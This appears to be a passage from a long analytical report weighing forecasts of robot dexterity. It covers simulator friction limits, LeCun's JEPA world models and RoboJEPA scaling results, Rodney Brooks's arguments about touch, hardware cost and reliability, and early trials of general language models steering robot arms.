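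Forecasts from this camp are hard to score. In describing its plan, NVIDIA gives no date by which simulated experience should produce a given skill. The well-known remarks of Jensen Huang, its chief executive, and Jim Fan, one of its leading robotics researchers, are also too vague to test. According to Chatellier, Li wrote in 2025 that spatial intelligence would revolutionise robotics, but did not say when.

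Ball and Spencer came a little closer to a testable claim in *Genie 3*, writing that the model made it possible to train agents in an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments. DeepMind's SIMA agent has since pursued goals inside such worlds. But the Genie 4 announcement still lists worlds where agents learn new skills as a future application, so the promise was unfulfilled in autumn 2026.

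### Friction and fitted simulations

Critics object that simulators are least accurate where handling is most difficult. Imagine a robot holding a half-kilogram plate upright between two fingers. Friction has to support the plate's weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least

N = m·g / (2μ)

where m is the plate's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures how well the fingers grip the surface. A dry plate with μ = 0.5 needs 4.9 newtons, and a wet one with μ = 0.2 needs 12.3. A policy that learned to press with 6 newtons in a simulator set to 0.5 would drop the wet plate.

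Randomising the friction coefficient μ between 0.2 and 0.5 would tend to make the policy grip everything at 12 newtons or more, which is safe for plates but might crush a paper cup. A better policy would start gently and tighten its grip when it detected a slip. Learning this requires a simulator that models slipping realistically.

Many physics engines simplify contact to keep the calculation fast and stable. The widely used MuJoCo lets objects overlap slightly, so in a tight fit a simulated part can slide into place where a real one would jam. Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because training can reward a policy for exploiting them. Cloth, cables and food need more elaborate models, and even an accurate model is of little use without measurements of the particular object, such as the stiffness of a sponge.

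Supporters reply that AI models can now fit a simulation to a real scene, as GPT-6 Astra did in the case Huxiu describes. *Physical AI* reports a more systematic test, in which a coding agent running Astra rebuilt robot workspaces from video and then wrote control programs inside the simulation. Of 18 tasks, 10 worked in simulation and 8 of those also worked on the real robots, so most of the failures came before the program reached a robot.

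Results on a larger test, Video2World, are much weaker. AI agents had to use a video to rebuild both a scene and the task performed in it. The best of nine systems succeeded on 25.5% of 222 cases, compared with 58.8% for reconstructions made with human help. Astra recovered shapes more accurately than any other agent but succeeded on only 10.7%, so accurate shapes are not enough to make a scene usable.

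Some physical quantities also can't be determined from ordinary recordings. If a robot holds the half-kilogram plate at 12.3 newtons and it doesn't slip, the recording shows only that μ is at least 0.2. To find the actual value, the robot has to loosen its grip until the plate starts to slide. *Physical AI* gives a similar example of a drawer that sticks in a real kitchen but opens easily in the reconstruction. Computation alone can't reveal the cause, a soft-closing damper. Engineers find it only by pulling the drawer with a gripper that measures force. Once they add the damper to the simulation, a robot can practise on thousands of variations of that drawer.

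## The case for new predictive architectures

Engineers had to find the drawer's damper and add it to the simulation themselves. Supporters of new predictive architectures want a network to learn how drawers, plates and cloth behave by watching them, and to keep only the information that helps it predict what happens next.

Yann LeCun makes the best-known case for new predictive architectures. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he contrasts text with video. A language model can't predict the next word with certainty, but it can give each word a probability because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to compute a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames of a video, and many details of the next frame depend on things the camera never recorded. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, LeCun gives the example of a pen balanced on a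 hand. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall, but not exactly which way. LeCun argues that predicting every pixel is impossible, and says he spent about ten years failing to train networks to do it.

An invented example shows how unpredictable detail can dominate training. Suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels, each either 0 or 1. One pixel shows whether a cup has fallen, and the other 999 show leaves that flicker at random. The best guess for a leaf pixel is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. A network that guesses 0.5 for every pixel has a total error of 250, and learning to predict the cup perfectly lowers it only to 249.75.

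The cup still affects training, so a large enough network would eventually learn about it. Modern video generators also draw one possible future, such as the pen falling to the left, instead of a blurred average of all of them. LeCun's argument therefore works better as a claim about wasted effort than about impossibility. *The Flip Test* supports the claim about wasted effort, since its video models drew convincing endings but were wrong about whether a box would tip.

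LeCun's remedy is to predict in a more abstract space, as scientists do. For example, the gas law PV = nRT predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount, without using the position of each molecule.

The argument also depends on planning. A system that can predict what an action would do before taking it can search for actions that lead to a goal, even in situations it has never met. LeCun says that a pure language model does not search this way, though he accepts that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and select the best. He also makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where most of the reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. GPT-6 Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3, where it wrote programs to predict what its moves would do, fits within that exception but suggests that the exception is broad.

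LeCun supported the case with a calculation at Davos in January 2025 (World Economic Forum, *Debating Technology*, transcript). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives roughly two megabytes of visual data a second. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, as much as the text used to train a large language model. But what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, and LeCun himself says most of the detail isn't worth keeping. The leading general models also train on images and video now. The calculation is a good reason to learn from video, but not a reason to prefer one way of doing so.

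### How a JEPA works

LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has two main parts. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives a compact version for robots. An encoder E turns an observation o, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers, the embedding e. A predictor P takes that embedding and a proposed action a, and estimates the next embedding:

e_k = E(o_k)

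ê_{k+1} = P(e_k, a_k)

During training, the robot has already carried out the action, so the encoder can also process the image that followed. The loss compares the two embeddings:

L = average of ‖P(E(o_k), a_k) − E(o_{k+1})‖² + λ·R(E)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the actual one. It doesn't require the network to reconstruct the image, so the encoder can omit the leaves.

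Without the second term, training could reach a useless solution in which the encoder outputs the same numbers for every image and the predictor repeats them with zero error. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the design to driving, describes this failure, known as collapse. The penalty R(E) grows when the embeddings bunch together, and λ sets its weight. One such penalty, SIGReg, pushes the embeddings of different images to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. Another way to prevent collapse is to train the encoder beforehand and then freeze it.

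To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and applies the predictor repeatedly, using each predicted embedding as the input for the next step. It then looks for the H actions that minimise

‖ê_{k+H} − e_goal‖

Suppose an encoder has learned to summarise a picture of a shelf as one number, the position of a cup in centimetres. The predictor has learned from recorded pushes that the cup moves nine-tenths as far as the gripper pushes, so ê = e + 0.9a, where e is the cup's current position, a is the length of the push and ê is the predicted position. The cup is at 10 cm, and the goal picture shows it at 30 cm.

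| Two pushes | Predicted position | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm, then 10 cm | 28.0 | 2.0 |
| 11 cm, then 11 cm | 29.8 | 0.2 |
| 12 cm, then 12 cm | 31.6 | 1.6 |

The robot makes the first 11-centimetre push, takes a new picture and plans again. If the cup sticks slightly and reaches only the 19-centimetre mark, the next plan starts from there. A collapsed encoder would give every row a distance of zero, so the planner could not rank them.

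Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, so planners usually try random sequences of actions, keep the best, try new ones close to those, and repeat. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports about 16 seconds per action for one JEPA, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generated pixels under comparable conditions. Sixteen seconds is still very slow for a robot handling objects.

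The loss also creates a risk because it rewards the encoder for dropping whatever is hard to predict, including details that decide the outcome. A few millimetres determine whether the box at the table's edge tips over. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) describes an October 2026 paper that explains how this weakness can make simply predicting the next embedding fail for robot control. The paper's remedy uses inverse dynamics, which means inferring the action that connected two successive states. To support this, the encoder has to keep small differences that the robot's actions caused.

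### From V-JEPA 2 to RoboJEPA

Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025, while LeCun was still its chief AI scientist. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the model first learned from more than a million hours of internet video with no record of actions. A second version, V-JEPA 2-AC, then learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot video.

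Researchers ran it on robot arms in two laboratories without collecting any data there or training it for the task, and it picked up and placed objects to match goal pictures. Meta reported a success rate of 65% to 80% with unfamiliar objects. The researchers helped by also giving it pictures of intermediate stages, such as the gripper closed around the object. But robot recordings made up less than 0.01% of the training hours. If results like this carried over to harder tasks, the enormous robot datasets that Goldberg thought necessary would matter much less.

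In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) tested how the approach improves with scale. They froze an updated V-JEPA encoder and trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recordings from 12 kinds of robot, over a hundred times as much data as V-JEPA 2-AC used. They measured how far the predicted embeddings were from the actual ones over nine steps. The two sets of test scenes came from DROID, a collection of real robot-arm recordings, and RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen.

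They compared four scaling laws. The standard one has the same form as the earlier law for data, with a fixed exponent, but uses C, the computing power spent on training. In the second-order version, the exponent changes as C grows:

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C)

The "broken" law allows the slope to change at a breakpoint, and the "unified" law is another flexible formula. Zholus and colleagues fitted each curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters, then checked its forecasts for the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions.

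| Scaling law | Forecast error on DROID | Forecast error on RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| Standard power law | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Second-order power law | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Broken | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| Unified | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |

The fitted numbers for DROID show why the second-order law did best. Under that law, each tenfold increase in computation removes a larger share of the removable error than the last. The increase multiplies that error by roughly 0.6 at around 10^20 operations and by less than 0.4 at around 10^22, so the total error drops quickly towards a fairly high floor of 0.218. A curve with a fixed exponent cannot bend in this way. Fitting it to the same points gives a lower floor, 0.182, and it predicts larger gains than the bigger models achieved.

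These forecast errors are small beside a total error of about 0.22, but they matter because the removable error left at that point is also only a few thousandths. At 10^24 operations, about ten times the largest run, the standard curve predicts an error of 0.208 and the second-order curve 0.219. That difference could change a laboratory's decision about whether to pay for the run. The winning curve's record slightly overstates its accuracy, because Zholus and colleagues chose it for its success on the same two model sizes.

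They conclude that their models are close to saturation on the available data, and that further progress will probably need more varied robot recordings. This is awkward for those who hoped a better architecture would reduce the need for such recordings. But the fitted floor depends on the training method. It fell when the models had to predict ten steps from their own earlier predictions in the final phase of training, instead of two, and some of the images were sharper.

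The same change mattered even more for planning. With the shorter predictions, small models often beat large ones at reaching around an obstacle, but with the longer ones, results improved steadily as computing power increased. Models could move the arm to a target from about 10^20 operations, but none could push an object towards a target until about 10^22. Prediction error fell smoothly throughout, so it would not have been possible to tell from that curve alone when the models would learn to push things.

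The largest models had mixed results on a real robot arm. Zholus and colleagues also tested two of Physical Intelligence's VLAs, π0-FAST and π0.5. The table shows success rates.

| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

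Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the VLAs directly with RoboJEPA, because the VLAs received written instructions and RoboJEPA received a photograph of the finished task. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" was rare in its training data. RoboJEPA avoids that problem, but someone has to supply the photograph, and the researchers took theirs after placing the object by hand. Getting a photograph this way would defeat the purpose of having a robot load a dishwasher, because someone would have to load it first.

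### Predicting the future and the action together

World-action models are a rival form of the same idea. A JEPA takes an action and predicts its result, so it needs a separate search to choose the action. A world-action model predicts the future scene o′ and the action a together, from the present scene o and an instruction ℓ. By the ordinary rules of probability, that prediction splits into two parts:

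p(o′, a | o, ℓ) = p(o′ | o, ℓ) · p(a | o, o′, ℓ)

The first part describes what should happen next if the task goes well, and the second describes the movement that would make it happen. Video without any record of movements can train the first part, which helps explain why human video improved *UniWAM* once its dataset was large enough. Gamble describes a similar split at the humanoid maker 1X, where one model learns from internet and first-person video to predict what should happen, and a second turns those predictions into robot movements.

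A world-action model can respond faster than a JEPA planner because it does not have to search, and it can follow written instructions. But it learns mostly from successful demonstrations, so it tends to reproduce what people did. A JEPA planner can evaluate an action that nobody demonstrated and reject it if the predicted result is bad, provided it has learned from its training data what such actions do.

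LeCun's complaint about pixels applies to world-action models that generate video but not to those that predict an abstract summary, so what a model should predict is a separate question from whether it should also output actions. Developers can also combine the approaches. Zholus and colleagues cite one system in which a policy suggests options for the next stage of a task and a world model scores them. RoboJEPA's search starts from random movements, so a policy that proposed sensible ones might greatly reduce the computation needed.

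The evidence doesn't yet show which form is better. Dyna Robotics scaled a world-action model to a million hours of human and robot video and measured how well it predicted actions. Zholus and colleagues measured how well their model predicted embeddings, so neither scaling curve can be converted into the other.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and incorporated Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris the following month, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. By 19 December, the company was seeking a valuation of about $3.5 billion, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at that valuation, before the new investment. The investors include Samsung and NVIDIA, although AMI's approach rivals NVIDIA's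 own simulation strategy.

AMI Labs plans to build world models for uses such as factory control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare. It had not announced a product by autumn 2026. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) summarises a September panel at which Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase". Begeek's *World models* (2026) says that even partners and suppliers of such start-ups sometimes don't know what the start-ups are making, and suggests that the companies keep quiet so that competitors can't copy them.

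AMI researchers' most notable publication is H-JEPA, whose paper and code came out on 5 October 2026. It stacks several JEPAs. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below and passes it subgoals. The design follows LeCun's view that long-range predictions have to leave out more detail, just as someone planning a trip to Paris doesn't start with muscle movements. French Tech Journal reports that three levels raised success in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%.

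That is a large gain, but *H-JEPA* (2026) acknowledges that the versions with different numbers of levels were trained with different amounts of compute. The maze is also far simpler than a kitchen. French Tech Journal also counts RoboJEPA among AMI's achievements, but the researchers did that work at Meta. One of its senior authors, Mahmoud Assran, has since joined AMI.

FutureSearch's median forecast for AMI's first public release is March 2028. How this forecast resolves will depend on what counts as a release, since H-JEPA's code is already public.

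### LeCun's dated predictions

LeCun has put dates on more of his claims than most people in this debate. He made four checkable predictions at Davos in January 2025. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) records another from April 2026.

| Made | Prediction | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Wristbands that read muscle signals arrive "this year" | End of 2025 | Correct |
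| January 2025 | No human-level AI within two years | January 2027 | Very likely correct |
| January 2025 | A new paradigm for AI architectures emerges within three to five years | January 2028 to January 2030 | Running |
| January 2025 | Within five years, nobody sensible uses a language model as the central component of an AI system | January 2030 | Running |
| April 2026 | At best, AI is on a good path to human intelligence within five years, but not there | April 2031 | Running |

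Only the first forecast was due by the end of 2026, and it doesn't concern spatial reasoning. It was also easy to make, because LeCun worked at Meta, which began selling such a wristband in September 2025.

The second prediction has a few weeks left to run. LeCun defines human-level AI as a system with all the capabilities of people, and GPT-6 Astra's 41-point deficit on physical and spatial logic means it does not yet qualify. Someone who judged AI mainly on mathematics might score the prediction differently.

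The forecasts about a new paradigm are more important and much less certain. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* suggests a crude starting point, Lindy's law, which assumes that something that has lasted t₀ years has this chance of ending within another t:

t / (t₀ + t)

Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, about seven and a half years before LeCun spoke at Davos. The rule therefore gives a 40% chance of an equally important advance in the five years after his talk, by January 2030. Nearly two of those years have passed without one, which lowers the chance to about 25%. The rule leaves out everything known about JEPAs, and current research spending could justify a higher figure. But LeCun's fourth prediction also requires the new paradigm to replace the old one almost everywhere by then, which should be considerably less likely than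 its arrival alone. FutureSearch gives a 21% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

None of LeCun's dated predictions mentions a spatial or physical task, so even if they all came true, that would not show he was right about how the gaps close. Language models could be replaced by a design that does not use abstract prediction.

### The missing comparison at matched cost

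Critics object that no predictive architecture has beaten a large general model at the same cost. This still seems true as of December 2026, although two results come close to answering part of the objection.

When Meta connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, the combined system achieved the best results among models of about 8 billion parameters on several video question-answering tests. That suggests a JEPA makes a good encoder for its size. However, V-JEPA 2 needed the language model to answer the questions, and the comparison did not include the largest general models.

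The other is a study by LeCun and Randall Balestriero from 29 October 2026. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...*, reports their claim that a small, well-fed model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. But training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so the smaller model would need just as much compute if it processed 660 times as much data. A better internal picture also doesn't guarantee better actions. *VLM4VLA* found that models good at answering questions weren't necessarily good at acting.

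The available results on real robots, by contrast, slightly favor GPT-6 Astra. It put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts in the trials Huxiu described, while the largest RoboJEPA completed 27% of its pick-and-place attempts. The robots, tasks and software all differed, and Astra surely cost far more to train, so this comparison can't settle the matter either.

LeCun replies that success with language reveals little about the physical world. "Language is easy," he said at Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), noting that systems able to pass the bar exam had not produced domestic robots or fully self-driving cars. This is a fair reason to doubt that current methods are sufficient. But JEPAs haven't produced such robots or cars either, so his argument supports looking for alternatives in general more than it supports JEPAs.

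The camp can also argue that nobody has given its design a comparable computing budget. RoboJEPA's largest run used about a two-hundredth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, a language model from 2023. But under RoboJEPA's own scaling law, ten times more computing would lower its error by only about 2%, which weakens the argument. To gain much from a larger budget, the camp will probably have to use it for more varied data, or for training the encoder and predictor together, which Zholus and colleagues have not yet tried at this scale.

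## The case that touch, hardware and reliability set the pace

Some forecasters accept that models will reason better each year, but expect the pace of physical automation to depend mainly on touch sensors, motors, batteries and how rarely robots make mistakes. They argue that more training of any kind would do little for a robot if its data lack information about touch, or if its fingers wear out.

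Rodney Brooks is the best-known advocate of this view. He co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, and Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of factory robots with humanoid upper bodies. He has decades of experience but also a commercial reason to be sceptical of humanoids, because his current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with them for investors' money.

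In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people already had good ways to record them. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. The American humanoid makers Figure and Tesla nevertheless planned to train their robots mainly on video of people working with their hands. Brooks thinks that they are collecting the wrong data and that more of it won't produce dexterity.

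Language models are an awkward precedent for this argument. Brooks acknowledges that researchers had long thought machines would need experience of the world to use language well, and that machines got much further on text alone than expected. To show that video is different from text, he has to identify what video leaves out and explain why a robot needs it.

### What hands feel

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. They come in four types, and sensors in the muscles and tendons provide additional information.

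| Sensor | What it responds to |
|---|---|
| Merkel cells | Gentle indentation, which reveals shape and texture |
| Meissner corpuscles | Faint vibrations as an object starts to slip |
| Pacinian corpuscles | Vibrations from farther away, such as rumbling in the ground |
| Ruffini endings | Stretching of the skin |
| Muscle spindles | A muscle's length and how it stretches |
| Golgi tendon organs | Tension in a muscle, and so the force it applies |

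A camera records force only through its visible effects. If a hand squeezes an object of stiffness k with force F, the surface gives way by

x = F / k

Suppose the force is 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. A sponge with a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimetre deforms by 20 millimetres, and a glass with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per millimetre deforms by a hundredth of a millimetre. In the image from a camera half a metre away with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the sponge's surface moves by 40 pixels and the glass's by a fiftieth of a pixel. Doubling the force on the glass would cause no visible change.

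This helps explain why learning from demonstrations works for towels and T-shirts. Brooks quotes Benjie Holson, a colleague at Robust.AI, who says folding cloth needs little force, a simple pinch and precision of only one to three centimetres. He adds that people who steer robots usually feel no force at the wrist and can do little more with the robot's fingers than open and close them.

To try to fill this gap, Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT attached a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand. The wearer's fingers control the robot's fingers, which have sensors that record what they touch. The wearer also feels some of the resistance at the joints.

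Brooks uses two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden to show how much touch matters. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numbed, and she drops and fumbles matches and takes about four times as long. But she had learned the task with normal touch, so the videos show the effect of suddenly losing a sense and leave open whether a robot could learn the task with different senses.

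### Substitutes for touch

One reader of the essay made a similar objection, suggesting that robots could use infrared, ultrasound or accelerometers instead. Brooks replied that he did not object to those solutions and was arguing only against learning from ordinary video. That makes his claim easier to defend but much narrower, since a company could meet his objection by adding sensors.

Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. Touch also lets people find things they can't see, such as keys at the bottom of a bag.

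A recent robot experiment supports Brooks in part. In the peg-insertion study described earlier, training without force readings raised the failure rate on a real arm from 6% to 44%. (GPT-6 Astra's trouble with the puzzle piece points the same way.)

But the successful policies used only the overall force on the fingertips, which is far less information than human skin provides. They also learned to use this force in simulation, so nobody had to record a person's sense of touch. The recordings that Brooks considers missing were therefore unnecessary, at least for fitting rigid parts together.

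Robot makers are also adding touch sensors quickly. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* describes a hand whose skin detects pressure and contact across its fingertips and surfaces. 1X says the hand matches or exceeds people at fine manipulation and lists tasks such as picking coins from a wallet and plugging in a USB-C charger, but the list doesn't show how often the hand succeeds. The newest version of Iron, a humanoid from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, has 1,500 touch sensors, fewer than a tenth as many as one human hand.

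### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since. In March 2025 he added new ones that run to January 2036. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

| Made | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Dexterous robot hands generally available no earlier than 2030, and by 2040 | Running |
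| 2018 | Robot that can get around almost any US home: laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product no earlier than 2030 | First date correct, second running |
| 2018 | Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help, no earlier than 2028 | Running, but Brooks already counts it as correct |
| 2018 | Robots in use that carry parcels from a vehicle into a house, no earlier than 2028 | Running, but Brooks already counts it as correct |
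| 2025 | Dexterity of robots in use still "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036 | Running |
| 2025 | Walking humanoids still unsafe close to people, unless they use new types of mechanical system | Running |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks concludes that he has been slightly too optimistic overall. For example, he thought a laboratory might demonstrate parcel delivery as early as 2025, but none had. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, also reports no demonstration of a robot that can cope with a typical cluttered home.

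This is a better record than most forecasters in this debate can show, but it is easy to overrate. A "no earlier than" prediction comes true if nothing happens. Brooks also gives no probabilities, scores his own predictions, and sets no threshold for "pathetic". He has a category for achievements that look like what he predicted but secretly depend on human help. That is a sensible precaution with teleoperated robots, but it gives him some discretion over the result.

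The 2025 essay contains a riskier claim, that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. One such use before September 2035 could refute it, if people agreed on what counts as minimal dexterity.

### XPeng's hands

XPeng provides some of the best-known evidence about durability. At an event in Guangzhou on 5 November 2025, its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, described a year of trials with the humanoid robot Iron in the company's factory. Iron tightened screws with a drill, which XPeng had expected to be the easiest task to automate. Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day* (2025), written by a reporter who was there, says the company concluded that Iron performed worse than employees and cost too much to repair and replace. GMT8 Press' *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (2025) adds that the robots wore out quickly,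 and that making one hand cost as much as employing a worker for several years.

In a more dramatic version of the story, the hands wore out within a month. Neither of these reports from the day of the event gives that figure, so it should be treated as unconfirmed. The exact lifetime matters because it determines the cost of replacing hands:

hand cost relative to wages = price in years of wages / working life in years

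Suppose a robot hand costs three years of a worker's wages. If it lasts a month, replacing it costs 36 times as much as paying the worker. If it lasts a year, it costs three times as much. It would have to last three years to break even, assuming the rest of the robot were free and worked as fast as a person.

A cheaper hand would help as much as a tougher one. FedEx's *From Demo To Deployment*, a promotional account, says the manufacturer Linkerbot sells an entry-level hand for a twentieth of the price of competing products. In the example above, a hand at a twentieth of the price would break even after about eight weeks, though a basic hand may not be able to do the same work.

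XPeng's forecasts have become more optimistic since the trial. In 2025 its chief executive estimated that humanoids were three to five years from industrial uses and five to ten years from being safe and useful in homes at scale. Poultney (2026), in *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut*, reports that the company's co-president now expects its robot to reach homes in one to two years. Both forecasts could be right if a few early customers buy robots in 2028 and widespread use takes several more years.

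### Batteries and falls

Short battery life makes humanoid robots more expensive to use but doesn't rule them out. Live in the Future's *The Humanoid Robot Industry Shipped 13,000 Units Last Year* reports that Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit worked at Amazon for 30 minutes at a time, then charged for nine minutes. On that schedule, a robot works 77% of the time, or about six hours of an eight-hour shift, so four robots can do the work of three that never need charging.

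Battery energy density improves by 5% to 8% a year, according to Live in the Future, and at that rate would take 9 to 14 years to double. Changing the robot is quicker. For example, Sanctuary AI put its humanoid on wheels, which use about a tenth as much energy as legs.

In January 2026, Brooks complained that humanoids could not recharge themselves. His complaint may already be out of date, since Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China* reports that the robot, Iron, can find a charging cabin and plug itself in.

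The danger from heavy walking robots is harder to remove. Most current humanoids keep their balance by using powerful motors to correct a stumble, and if the robot falls anyway, its fast-moving metal limbs can hit someone. The fall itself releases energy

E = m·g·h

where m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of its centre of mass. Doubling all of a robot's dimensions multiplies m by eight and h by two, so the fall releases 16 times as much energy. This is why the small humanoids that people stand beside at exhibitions are a poor guide to the safety of large ones. Brooks advises staying at least three metres away from a full-size robot while it walks.

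An emergency stop button doesn't make a balancing robot safe to be near, because the robot may fall when its motors lose power. Lighter robots are safer, but they can't carry much or support an elderly person who needs help standing. A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently speaking for Agility, called a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely work beside people in industry "a conservative timeline". That plan would succeed by about September 2027.

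### How errors multiply

Long tasks require much higher reliability per step than short demonstrations. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. The table gives this probability for a 20-step task. It also shows how often a person would have to intervene if a robot performed 500 separate operations in an eight-hour shift and needed help after each failure.

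| Success rate per step | 20-step task succeeds | Interventions per shift | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0.7% | 110 | 4 minutes |
| 95% | 36% | 25 | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 5 | 96 minutes |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.5 | 16 hours |

According to Live in the Future, industrial customers want a success rate of at least 95% before they leave a robot unsupervised. Even at that rate, one person could look after several robots only if each problem took a minute or two to fix.

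The formula is too pessimistic for a robot that notices a failure and tries again. Let r be the share of failures that the robot can detect and undo. With one retry, the success rate for each step becomes

p′ = p + (1 − p)·r·p

A robot that completes each step 95% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps in a row. If it can notice and undo 90% of its failures and retry those steps once, its success rate per step rises to 99.3%, and its chance of completing all 20 rises to 86%. If it can recover from only 50% of its failures, the chance is 59%. Touch may also help the robot notice failures, because a camera can't always tell whether a plug is fully in its socket. Some failures, such as a broken glass, can't be undone.

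Failures may also be related. If a robot always fails in 5% of kitchens because of an unfamiliar cupboard handle but never fails elsewhere, it completes 95% of its 20-step tasks, and retrying the failed ones wouldn't help.

### Jobs that need little dexterity

Many useful jobs avoid most of these problems. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* reports that Digit robots carry bins at a Schaeffler car-parts plant for roughly the cost of human labour. Toyota's Canadian plant uses Digit to load totes, and a dropped tote usually does no damage.

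Brooks expects progress from specialised tools. He concedes that suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles. He also concedes that developers might be able to train them using images alone, because the flexible cup adapts to the object's shape. Packaging companies choose plastics that don't tear when suction cups lift them. Hardware limits therefore most affect the plan to build one humanoid that can replace a worker at almost any task.

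Brooks's complaint that companies rely on teleoperation for live demonstrations is also evidence against the hardware explanation. If a person can steer a robot through a task, its hands and motors can do that task at least once, and the robot needs a better policy. Gasgoo similarly describes the robot's "brain" as the core weakness, though not the only one. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says its factory robots do only simple assembly, less efficiently than people, and need retraining for each new task. Better learning could fix the retraining problem, but a few minutes of teleoperation can't show whether a hand will survive a year of work.

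## What happened when general-purpose language models controlled robots

When a person steers a robot remotely, they supply the judgement that the robot's control policy lacks. Since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, researchers have had general-purpose language models do the steering instead. These trials are the most direct test so far of whether general ability carries over to physical action.

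The idea is older than ChatGPT. Williams describes SayCan, a Google system from April 2022 in which a language model planned the steps of a job, such as cleaning up a spill, and other software carried them out. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI expected off-the-shelf models to play a growing part in the "cognitive components" of robot tasks, such as deciding where objects belong. That forecast was right, but by September Astra was also choosing exactly where the gripper should go.

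### From camera images to movement

*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up, in which Astra controls two simulated arms. At each turn, the model receives one image from the robot's head and one from each wrist, plus the measured positions of both arms. It replies with a target position and angle for a gripper, and how far the gripper should open. Conventional planning software works out how the joints must turn and moves the arm. The model then receives new images and a report of how far the gripper ended up from its target, and chooses again. In some other trials, the model writes programs that issue the commands.

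This set-up tests whether a model can locate objects, choose a sensible grasp and notice its own mistakes. It mostly leaves out the control of individual joints. In tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or used simple orientation tools. Huxiu reports that Astra lasted only five seconds when it directly controlled a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second, because it couldn't respond fast enough.

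Astra also could set how wide Wang and colleagues' robot opened its gripper, but not how hard it pressed. Their benchmark, RoboDojo, limits each attempt to 500 control steps, or about 20 seconds of movement, but does not limit how long the model thinks. The simulator pauses while the model decides, so an egg rolling towards the edge of a table stops, whereas a real egg would keep rolling.

### Trials on real arms

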